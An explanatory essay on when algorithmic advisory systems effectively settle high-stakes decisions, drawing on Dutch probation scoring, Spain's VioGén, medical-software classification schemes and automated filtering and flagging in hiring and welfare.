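# How close an AI system is to a high-stakes decision, and when its advice amounts to deciding

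## High-stakes decisions and the systems that advise on them

An advisory system is software whose output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, goes to a person with formal authority over the outcome. Police forces, banks, employers and probation services use such systems, and a person signs the result. These arrangements look much alike on paper, but the person who signs may do nearly all of the deciding or almost none of it.

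Dutch probation work shows how hard it can be to tell when advice amounts to deciding. Since 2018, probation officers in the Netherlands have used OxRec, a formula developed at Oxford University that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend within two years from thirteen personal characteristics, including age, sex and drug use. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, an investigation by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes the procedure. Officers must run OxRec in every case on which they advise. After gathering their information, they see a percentage and a category (low, medium or high), both of which go into their report automatically. The next step on the screen is the officer's own final judgement. Officers may depart from the score if they give reasons. A training podcast told them to use both the score and their own judgement, but added that their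 own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

The report goes to the prosecutor, who demands a sentence, and to the judge, who passes one. In 2023 and 2024 probation officers ran OxRec about 43,500 times a year, and their judgement matched its result in 78% of cases. Throughout that period, the probation service's software applied the formula for prisoners to non-prisoners and vice versa. The inspectors estimated by simulation that this and other defects put about 21% of results for general reoffending in the wrong risk category.

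The evidence is mixed on who or what had decided when a judge signed a sentence that followed the advice. Some of the five officers interviewed by the inspectors gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, and in doubtful cases it could tip the balance. Others insisted that they still had to justify their view in full and could depart from the score. Researchers at VU Amsterdam found that the score and the criminal record had the most influence on officers' final judgement, though they did not consider the score decisive. For violent reoffending, the score was the most influential factor. The state secretary conceded to parliament, in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that it is impossible to establish afterwards whether officers would have advised differently without the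 error, let alone whether courts would have ruled differently. Tony Bader, a technology executive, argues more generally in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a signature identifies who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it.

### What makes a decision consequential

A consequential decision is one that substantially affects a person's liberty, health, income, work, housing, education or access to services. Whether a decision qualifies depends on the interest at stake, the size of the effect and how easy the decision is to reverse.

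Legislators tend to start from the interest a decision affects, because lists are easy to apply. Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decision-making covers areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The EU's AI Act has its own list, which includes policing. One system can fall under several entries. VioGén, which Spanish police use to rate the risk that a man will attack the same woman again, probably falls under two, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026): assessing who may become a victim of crime, and deciding who is eligible for essential public assistance, in this case police protection. But a list of areas doesn't show how much is at stake, since refusing a mortgage and trimming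 an overdraft limit are both lending decisions.

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks, because a right to review is worth little if the harm happens first. Spanish police reassess each woman's risk at fixed intervals, so formally no rating is final. In January 2025, a woman named Lina reported her ex-partner in Benalmádena and was rated at "medium" risk, which meant a follow-up within 30 days. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and police arrested the ex-partner, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

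*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives examples of decisions with high, borderline and low stakes. A bank employee who grants or refuses a loan after reading a system's credit assessment is making a consequential decision, because it affects housing or income, the amounts can be large, and a refused applicant may lose the house before finding another lender. Price differences are a borderline case. Charging one customer slightly more once is minor, but if software charges the same groups more every time, the small sums add up to a large effect, so whether the decision counts as consequential depends on whether one looks at the single price or the pattern. An e-mail spam filter's decisions are trivial, since its user can usually recover a lost message from the spam folder. The degree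 of automation is a poor guide to the stakes, because the spam filter acts entirely on its own while a human decides on the loan.

### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer is the person who receives the output and has formal authority to decide. Colorado's statute covers most forms of output. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* quotes its list: predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores and other information that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The examples below come mostly from OxRec and from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's (2025) police protocol for VioGén-2, the current version of the Spanish system.

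- A score is a number: OxRec puts a suspect's chance of reoffending at 35%.
- A threshold is a cut-off that turns a number into a category: for general reoffending, OxRec's "medium" band runs from 30% to 50%.
- A rank is a place in an order: a procurement director sees one supplier at the top of a list and another at the bottom.
- A flag marks a case for attention: VioGén-2 labels some cases as potentially lethal in the report that goes to the judge.
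- A summary condenses material: a manager reads a one-page digest of the evidence instead of the file.
- A recommendation proposes a course of action: along with the flag, VioGén-2 advises the court to carry out further assessments.
- A draft decision is a text ready for someone to edit and sign: an official opens a benefit claim and finds the refusal letter already written.

Thresholds deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because whoever sets them settles part of a case before an officer sees it. Dutch probation officers also use STATIC-99R, a tool for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and its "high" category begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending. On OxRec's scale for general reoffending, 19.6% would be "low". The two tools predict different offences, so the cut-offs need not match, but officers see only the STATIC-99R category, not the percentage. The Inspectie Justitie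 en Veiligheid warns that they may misread the category.

### The decision chain and the people in it

A decision chain is the sequence of steps, by people and by software, from the first input to the effect on the person concerned. In a typical Dutch case, the prosecutor asks the probation service for advice on a suspect. An officer interviews the suspect, consults the records and works through nine areas of life, such as housing, finances and addiction. After OxRec produces its score, the officer decides the level of risk and proposes conditions, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. The prosecutor then makes a sentencing demand, and the judge rules. The officer is the reviewer for the risk assessment, while the judge, who sees the same score on paper, is the reviewer for the sentence. Inspectors found 97 published rulings that mention the score.

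The reviewer's work depends on two organisations, the supplier that provides the system and the deployer that uses it on cases. When the OxRec errors became public, Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, told NL Times, in *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), that they arose when the software went into the local system and that the original developers had no part in that. The work is rarely divided so cleanly. As Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, an organisation that deploys a system often inherits important choices that others have made. The probation service inherited weights calculated from Swedish prisoners released or held between 2001 and 2009. Dutch users also worked with their own definitions for eleven of the thirteen characteristics, counting voluntary work as having a job, for example. The deployer made the tool compulsory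 and placed the score just before the officer's own verdict, so even a supplier that builds a cautious tool can have very little say over how heavily people rely on it.

The Spanish chain is shorter. An officer fills in a form, and VioGén-2 automatically assigns one of four levels. The protocol describes the final decision as the officer's, but the officer may raise the level and not lower it, and every level carries protective measures that the police must apply at once. So an officer who accepts the level also accepts the minimum protection that goes with it.

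Adding people later in a decision chain does not guarantee more independent judgement. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman asked a court near Seville for a restraining order against her husband, a day after VioGén had rated her risk "negligible". The judge had full authority to grant it but refused, citing the same rating the police already had and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her (The New York Times, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024).

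### Stakes, proximity and accuracy

Arguments about such systems tend to confuse how serious the decision is, how close the system is to it, and how accurate the system is. Proximity means how little independent human judgement stands between the system's output and the outcome. The dispute over VioGén is an example of this confusion. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote an EU report on the system, told The New York Times that it "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. Spain's interior ministry defends VioGén by saying it has reduced violence, and government figures show repeat attacks falling from 40% of cases to about 15%. Both could be right, because Pavlou is objecting to the system's proximity to the decision while the ministry is defending its results, and neither addresses the other's point.

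Accuracy has two parts. One is whether people who go on to reoffend get higher scores than people who do not. Statisticians measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in the original Swedish study and 0.68 in the Dutch one. The other part is calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual reoffending rates. If a hundred people each have a predicted risk of 20%, about twenty of them should reoffend.

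Sources disagree about how much the software defects mattered. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid tested the possible combinations of inputs and found that the category for general reoffending was too low in 14.4% of them and too high in 6.7%. Fazel, who simulated 100,000 individuals, told NL Times that the reported underestimation changed the predicted risk by only about 1% on average. The calculations cover different populations, which may explain much of the gap. A small average change can also move a fair number of people across a cut-off if they were already close to it. Neither calculation measures how much officers relied on the score.

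The recent history of OxRec shows that a system's accuracy and its proximity to a decision can change separately. In the autumn of 2025 the probation service corrected the swapped formulas. This changed the accuracy of the scores, but they kept their place in the procedure and suspects' liberty was still at stake. On 12 February 2026 the service paused OxRec and turned to safeguards such as having a colleague check each assessment. The formula was as accurate as before and the courts were deciding the same kinds of case, but the score was no longer part of the decision process.

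The stakes can also change while other factors stay the same. Dutch officers use SCIL, a fourteen-item questionnaire, to decide whether to ask someone shorter and more concrete questions. A score below 20 points suggests a mild intellectual disability. If a court began to use the same score, just as directly, to choose between prison and a care institution, the questionnaire would be as accurate as before and people would rely on it as much. But a mistake that now leads to an awkward conversation could then put someone in the wrong place for years.

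The classification determines which legal duties, tests and safeguards apply. In Colorado, transparency and documentation duties will apply from January 2027 to tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, unless a pending lawsuit delays the statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In the EU, the classification can also determine whether a system is allowed at all. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid considers that OxRec would at first sight fall under the AI Act's ban on predicting crime by profiling. In its view, the tool is instead permitted, but heavily regulated as "high-risk", only because the officer's assessment does not rest on the profile alone. That argument gets weaker the more often officers simply adopt the score.

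## Scales for placing a system near to or far from a decision

An AI system is closer to a decision when less independent human judgement stands between its output and the outcome. This proximity is easier to judge in parts than as a whole. The parts are how specific the output is to the case, how many independent human steps follow it, what other evidence the reviewer has, and whether anyone can still stop or reverse the outcome. EU regulators use a similar phrase, "proximity to the final human decision", for legal purposes. Engineers and medical regulators have built scales that cover some of these parts, but none covers all of them.

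### The parts of proximity

The more specific an AI system's output is, the less the reviewer has to work out. A doctor given a list of four drugs that usually work against an infection still has to choose one, but a doctor given a drug and dose for a named patient only has to approve or reject it. Cautious wording and disclaimers make less difference than one might hope. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI that treats "directiveness" as a continuum. An output can become more directive as it gets more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should", according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to much of the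 paper in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but agreed that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such an output less directive.

Human steps after the output are hard to count because a step adds independent judgement only if the person taking it could reach a different result and has some basis for doing so. The judge near Seville who refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order relied partly on the police's rating. An organisation chart would show two steps, but for the part of the decision that rested on the rating, there was closer to one. The reviewer's competence also matters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to consider the real path from output to clinical action, including the qualifications of any human reviewer and how urgent the case is.

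A reviewer who has other evidence can check the system's output against it. A Dutch probation officer, for example, had interviewed the suspect before seeing the OxRec score. A manager who reads only a one-page digest of a file cannot make such a check or take account of facts the digest leaves out.

The last part, whether anyone can stop or reverse the outcome, also affects how high the stakes are. Here, proximity depends on whether a person gets another chance to judge before the harm happens. If a bank's software queues a refusal overnight and an employee reads the queue each morning, the employee can still catch a mistake. Once the letter has gone out, applicants can only appeal, and many never will.

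These parts don't add up to a score, and I would not weight them equally if they did. *Independent steps* deserve the most weight because the other parts matter largely through their effect on the judgement made in those steps. A specific output makes that judgement easier to skip, other evidence gives the reviewer material for it, and a delay gives the reviewer time for it.

VioGén-2 is closer to its decision than OxRec was, measured by the number of independent steps between the system's output and the decision. Three people in turn could depart from OxRec's score, while only one police officer reviews VioGén-2's rating, and that officer cannot lower it.

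### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before banks and courts needed to. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten levels of automation while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The best-known version comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In slightly simplified form, the levels are:

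1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out that option if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
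10. It decides and acts alone, and the person has no say.

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the reviewer is busy, distracted or on holiday and doesn't respond, nothing happens at level 5, but at level 6 the computer's choice takes effect. The two screens might still look almost the same, with one button for yes and another for no.

Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension by dividing a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has a level for each function instead of a single overall level. The ten levels mainly describe selecting and carrying out decisions. For gathering and analysis, "low" and "high" are usually precise enough.

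The table places three common systems on the scale. It assumes that a loan officer reads the credit score, that a recruiter reads the ranked list, and that no employee sees the refusal before it goes out.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | High | High | Level 1: the officer chooses | Low |
| Ranked list of applicants | High | High | Level 2 if the recruiter sees everyone, level 3 if only the top few | Low |
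| Automatic refusal | High | High | Level 7 or above | High |

The profile is useful because it separates systems that people often group together as "automated decisions". A credit score and an automatic refusal may use the same data and formula and differ only in the last two columns.

But a system's placement can easily change with how people use it, even if the software stays the same. If the bank tells its loan officers to refuse anyone who scores below 550, the score determines the outcome for those applicants and the officer only enters it. Similarly, a recruiter who can see a ranked list of all 200 applicants but stops reading after the tenth is in effect working from a shortlist.

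VioGén-2 doesn't fit any of the ten levels, because officers can overrule it in only one direction. They can raise the risk level it assigns, which resembles level 4 or 5 on the scale, but they can't lower it, which resembles level 7.

Some of these difficulties arise because the scale was built for a different purpose. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

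### The medical software matrix

The ten levels do not account for the stakes of a decision. A program that picks a song and one that picks a chemotherapy drug could both be at level 4. Medical regulators had to consider that difference, and in 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published a matrix that combines a program's role in a decision with the seriousness of the patient's condition.

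IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) distinguishes three roles. Software *informs* clinical management if its output will not trigger immediate or near-term action, as when it lists treatment options or collects data. It *drives* clinical management if clinicians use its output to guide the next test or treatment, for example when it sorts patients by urgency, detects early signs of disease or helps with a diagnosis. It *treats or diagnoses* if people or other devices will act on its output immediately or soon.

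The condition is *critical* if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is *serious* if accuracy is very important, for instance to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but there is normally time to notice a mistake. In a *non-serious* condition, the disease progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. Together, the role and the condition give a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest):

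| Role of the software | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | I | I | II |
| Drives | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

The IMDRF's examples of skin software show that two programs for the same disease can fall into different categories because they play different roles in the decision. One program measures the geometry of a lesion and the surrounding skin and identifies the lesion as malignant or benign. It falls into category IV because it provides the diagnosis and the condition is critical, since skin cancer can kill. Another program photographs the lesion and tracks its growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses for the diagnosis. It falls one category lower, in III, because it drives clinical management and the clinician is supposed to have other evidence.

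Risk scores show the reverse case, where the role is much the same but the condition differs. A score that predicts colorectal cancer in high-risk patients is in category III, one that predicts stroke or heart disease is in category II, and one that predicts migraine in healthy people is in category I.

The IMDRF seems to have found its own roles hard to apply. It files the stroke and heart disease score under the criterion for software that *informs* in a *critical* condition. But its explanation describes software that detects early signs of a disease that is not normally time-critical, which would be *driving* in a *serious* condition. It files the migraine score under *driving*, then explains that the output will not trigger any near-term action, which is how it defines *informing*. Neither slip changes the category, because in each case the two cells hold the same number. The wording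 would matter more to a manufacturer whose product fell between two cells with different numbers.

The category depends on the manufacturer's own statement of intended use, which describes what the software is for and in which conditions. If the statement covers several conditions, the highest category applies. If lay people will use the software in a serious condition without professional support, the condition counts as critical. The IMDRF also gives each program its own category even when it is a module in a larger system, so a program that "informs" stays in a low category even if another program acts on its output. The IMDRF describes the matrix as a shared vocabulary and never meant it to be law, and individual countries keep their own classifications.

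In January 2025 the Forum published a supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). It leaves the matrix in place and sets no categories of its own, and it doubts whether completely rigid categories are always possible or useful. It also covers software inside hardware devices, which the 2014 document left out. Its main contribution is a longer list of things to describe, several of which bear directly on proximity:

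- Timing: whether the output comes early, midway or late in the patient's care, relative to the final decision or action.
- Autonomy: whether a user considers the output before deciding, supervises software that can act without approval, reviews only some results, or does not intervene at all.
- Explainability: whether the user can evaluate the logic fully, partly or not at all.
- Dependence: whether the software is a single point of failure, and whether its output is the only information needed for the next action.
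- Frequency: whether there are so many alerts that users stop noticing them.

The IMDRF applies the list to a program that searches health records for people with prediabetes. Clinicians review every patient whose estimated risk is above a threshold, but the program does not show them the patients below it. The Forum calls this "conditionally" autonomous and notes that a missed patient could come to harm much later. It still rates the risk as fairly low, because the condition is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to catch it. The 2014 matrix has no cell for a program that advises clinicians on some patients and decides about the rest without their review.

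### How the FDA separates advice from devices

American law draws a single line where the IMDRF has a grid. Since December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The distinction has large consequences, since a device may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail:

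1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

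The first two criteria concern the software's inputs and have little to do with how close it is to a decision. A program that reads X-rays, for example, is a device no matter how tentative its advice. The other two relate much more directly to who decides. To apply them, the FDA considers how specific the output is, whether the clinician can check it, and how urgent the decision is.

So that users can check the software's advice, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data. One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines it relies on, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and flags expected information missing from the record,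 so a doctor who disagrees can find where the reasoning went wrong.

If a decision is critical and time-sensitive, the FDA assumes that the clinician won't have time to review the basis for the software's advice, however well the software presents it. A program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA oversight, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device both because the decision is urgent and because the alarm gives a specific diagnosis.

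A list of options meets the third criterion, even if it is prioritised, but a single diagnosis or treatment does not, because the FDA sees it as replacing or directing the professional's judgement. This distinction based on specificity was the most contested part of the rules and changed the most in 2026.

The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from September 2022, and reissued it on 29 January. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use.

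In 2022, urgency was part of the third criterion, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The revision also moved it to the fourth, as FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. This has a practical effect because the new leniency covers software that fails only the third criterion. An urgent single recommendation also fails the fourth, so it remains fully regulated.

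Lawyers differed in emphasis. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the FDA as softening its stance on single recommendations while keeping the same overall approach. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA had made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. The new exception also depends on whether only one option is appropriate, which is often what the doctor is supposed to judge, and software that shows a single option makes the alternatives harder to see.

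The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper leaves the legal line between devices and exempt software unchanged, but suggests assessing the risk of generative AI in medical devices with a grid closer to the IMDRF's. One axis runs from giving information, through directing action, to taking action with or without supervision. The other measures the harm if someone relies on a wrong output. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

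The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a request for comments and changes no policy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that neither manufacturers nor reviewers would have a consistent basis for placing a product on either axis. It also warned that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risks.

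The FDA's own examples support the Chamber's point about consistency. In the January guidance, a program that predicts cardiovascular events fails the third criterion, so the FDA is treating its prediction as a specific output or directive. The August paper uses a cardiovascular risk score as its example of *non-directive* information. The documents serve different purposes, so they don't formally contradict each other, but a company that wanted to know whether a risk score counts as directive would get two answers from the FDA in the same year.

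### A specific recommendation and a vague colour

These scales can miss how much people rely on a system's output. A hypothetical clinic uses one program that recommends a particular antibiotic for each patient with a urinary infection. Doctors check the patient's history and the local laboratory's results, and reject the recommendation nine times out of ten because they find it out of date. A second program colours each patient's name green, amber or red according to their long-term risk of heart disease. Nobody at the clinic knows exactly what amber means, but reception staff invite every red patient for a check-up and no one else, and a doctor signs the list without opening the records.

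Assume that both programs explain their reasoning well enough to satisfy the FDA, and that only one antibiotic is appropriate in each case. The scales then place them as follows:

| | Antibiotic recommendation | Risk colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (selecting a decision) | Level 4: suggests one option | Level 1: leaves the choice open |
| IMDRF matrix | II: drives, serious condition | II: drives, serious condition |
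| FDA guidance, 2026 | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| What happens in the clinic | Doctors judge for themselves | Staff follow the colour |

The ten-level scale ranks the pair in the wrong order, and the other two scales do not separate them. If the maker of the colour program described it as merely collecting information for a doctor to consider later, the IMDRF matrix would put it in category I, below the recommendation that hardly anyone follows.

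An assessor can get a better answer from the parts of proximity, provided that they look at the clinic and not just at the manual. On paper, both programs have one reviewer with full authority and access to the patient's record. The antibiotic recommendation is more specific than the vague colour, but in the clinic a doctor with other evidence makes an independent judgement after the recommendation, whereas the only step after the colour is a signature.

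The scales go wrong because they describe a system's design and intended use, not how people actually use it. The IMDRF was aware of this gap in 2014. Its list of influences on patient safety includes how far users depend on the output and whether they can detect errors, but it bases the category on only two factors, both taken from the manufacturer's statement. The FDA's fourth criterion likewise depends on whether the software is *intended* to let a professional check the advice, so the result is the same even if a doctor never checks it.

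Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automated systems, agreed with the researcher David Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They called the mismatch between the models' predictions and real life frustrating, and wanted researchers to study the problems that designers of real workplaces face instead of artificial tasks.

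One reasonable defence of design-based scales is that regulators often have to classify software before anyone uses it, when there is no behaviour to observe. Design also shows what could easily happen later. If the clinic's managers began to require a written reason for every rejected antibiotic recommendation, many doctors might start accepting the recommendations, and a level 4 system would then be very close to the decision without any change to its code.

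A system needs one rating for its design and another for its use. The design rating can be based on the manual, the statement of intended use and the screens. The use rating requires finding out what reviewers read before they decide, how long they take and what happens when they disagree with the output. Even the use rating doesn't measure how much the output changes outcomes, since staff who always follow a colour rating might have chosen the same patients without it.

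## Systems that act early and still settle the outcome

An AI system can finish its work weeks before anyone makes a decision and still settle the result, even though organisations often call such systems "preparatory". Its influence depends less on how early it acts than on whether someone later in the decision chain can notice and correct a mistake. They can do so only if the case reaches them, with the relevant facts, while there is still time to help the person concerned.

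Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, gives the example of a New Zealand law firm whose software screens enquiries. The software turns away a caller who lost their job 80 days ago because they don't meet the firm's criteria. Employees in New Zealand have 90 days to raise most grievances about a dismissal, so after ten more days the caller needs the employer's consent or official permission to pursue the claim. The software acted at the start of the process, but for this caller there was no later step, and no lawyer heard about the case.

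*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021), an analysis of European data protection law, describes how automation early in a process can rule out later outcomes even when people take part afterwards. Filtering, ranking, flagging and summarising can all do this, though they limit the reviewer in different ways.

### Filtering

A filter removes cases before the reviewer sees them. Suppose a system ranks 1,000 job applicants and passes the top 50 to a recruiter, who reads all 50 applications carefully without seeing the scores and hires 5 people. The recruiter chose every hire and did not rubber-stamp the system's ranking, but made only 45 of the 995 rejections. The system alone made the other 950, or about 95%.

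The override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the system's output, gives no information about mistakes among the 950 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened. Even if the recruiter turned down all ten of the system's top-ranked candidates, that would show independent judgement only about the 50.

Reading a random sample of the rejected files does reveal such mistakes. Suppose the recruiter reads 100 of the 950, mixed in with other applications so that nobody can tell which ones the system rejected, and finds 8 that deserved a place on the shortlist. The best estimate is that the filter discarded about 76 such applicants, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40 to 140. Finding none in the sample would be reassuring, but there could still be two dozen among the 950. Strydom similarly recommends that audits of screening tools check rejections more heavily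 than acceptances, because nobody sees a rejected enquiry, while a lawyer who receives an accepted one can still catch a mistake.

The 95% figure measures how many rejections no human judged, which is different from how many would have gone the other way if a human had. There were only five jobs, so if the recruiter had read all 1,000 applications, at most five different people would have been hired. The filter therefore changed the final result for at most ten people. That limit exists only because the number of jobs is fixed. A filter on claims for disability benefit has no such limit, because every eligible person it turns away loses a payment they would otherwise have received.

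Who answers for rejections of this kind is also at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit against a supplier of hiring software.

### Ranking

A ranking turns into a shortlist when the reviewer stops reading, and where they stop often depends on the time available. At five minutes per application, a recruiter would need 83 hours to read all 1,000, and one who has a single seven-hour day will read only the first 84. Nobody chose 84 as the cut-off, which makes a ranking harder to audit than a filter. An employer can look up a filter's threshold, but needs a record of which files the recruiter opened to find out where a ranking stopped mattering.

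Sorting applicants into colours has much the same effect. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a manager who looks first at "green" candidates, may review some "amber" ones, and only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. The successful candidate in the same round gets a proper human assessment.

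Averages can hide this difference. If the manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 80 red ones, the average is about two minutes per candidate. That sounds like a modest but real review, even though most candidates got only three seconds. Binns and Veale warn about the same pattern, in which an organisation has adequate human input overall but some of the people affected get none.

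Employers may not realise that their recruitment tools can settle outcomes early. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers, and its *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most of the employers had thought their tools only supported decisions. The employers volunteered to talk to the regulator, which did not audit them, so the findings are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is. They do suggest that an employer's description of a tool isn't good evidence of what it does.

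### Flagging for investigation

A flagged person stays in the process, but the flag changes what happens to them next. Even if the official who investigates finds nothing wrong, the investigation can do harm.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to select which parents to investigate among those who had claimed an allowance for taking time off work to look after a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes data that journalists obtained on 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

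The analysis depended on the random group, which showed how often different kinds of people make mistakes when no model selects whom to check. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistakes, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as those with a Swedish background. People without a university degree were more than three times as likely to face one as people with a degree, and people with below-median incomes were more than three times as likely as people with higher incomes.

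Another measure gives a more favourable picture of the model. Among the people it selected, those with a foreign background were 1.2 times as likely as the rest to have made a mistake. Governments often prefer this measure because it shows how many investigations find a mistake, but it does not show which groups bear the burden of investigations that find none.

The agency did not refute the analysis, but replied that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That defence covers only the end of the process, and a favourable decision does not help people pay their rent in the months before it. Lighthouse Reports (2024) described parents who had no money left for basic essentials and fraud investigators with enormous powers. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud involving this allowance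 and referred 1,686 of them to the police. The people in the other 3,834 cases had still gone through an investigation, however the agency had selected them.

The agency also argued that its models were more accurate than random selection. That may well be true, but a model's accuracy does not show how much it influences the outcome. The journalists had only the 2017 data and did not see the model's code, so they could not tell why it treated groups differently or whether it still did in later years. The agency has since discontinued the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

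Officials often describe such systems as "triage", which suggests a hospital treating the sickest patients first. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, proposes the term "automated suspicion" for systems that single people out for investigation. One example is a British tool for detecting sham marriages, which sorts engaged couples into green and red categories. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, could delay the weddings of couples in the red category for up to 70 days while it investigated. Officials interrupted ceremonies to ask about the couple's sex life and raided homes to check whether they shared a bed, and a couple who passed every check would still have gone through all of this.

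A flag can also determine who is at risk of refusal. Palmiotto describes the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa. The software issues an authorisation automatically unless it finds a match in a database or a risk profile, and officials handle only the applications with a match. So officials make every refusal, but they can refuse only applicants the software has flagged.

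### Summarising a file

A summary influences a decision by changing what the reviewer knows. The Home Office uses a large language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. A second tool searches and summarises official information about conditions in claimants' home countries.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots of the summary tool in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The participants logged 429 cases in total. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that the task normally took about 72 minutes. Specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Twenty-three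 percent of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries, which seems to mean six people, since only 26 answered the survey that the Home Office analysed.

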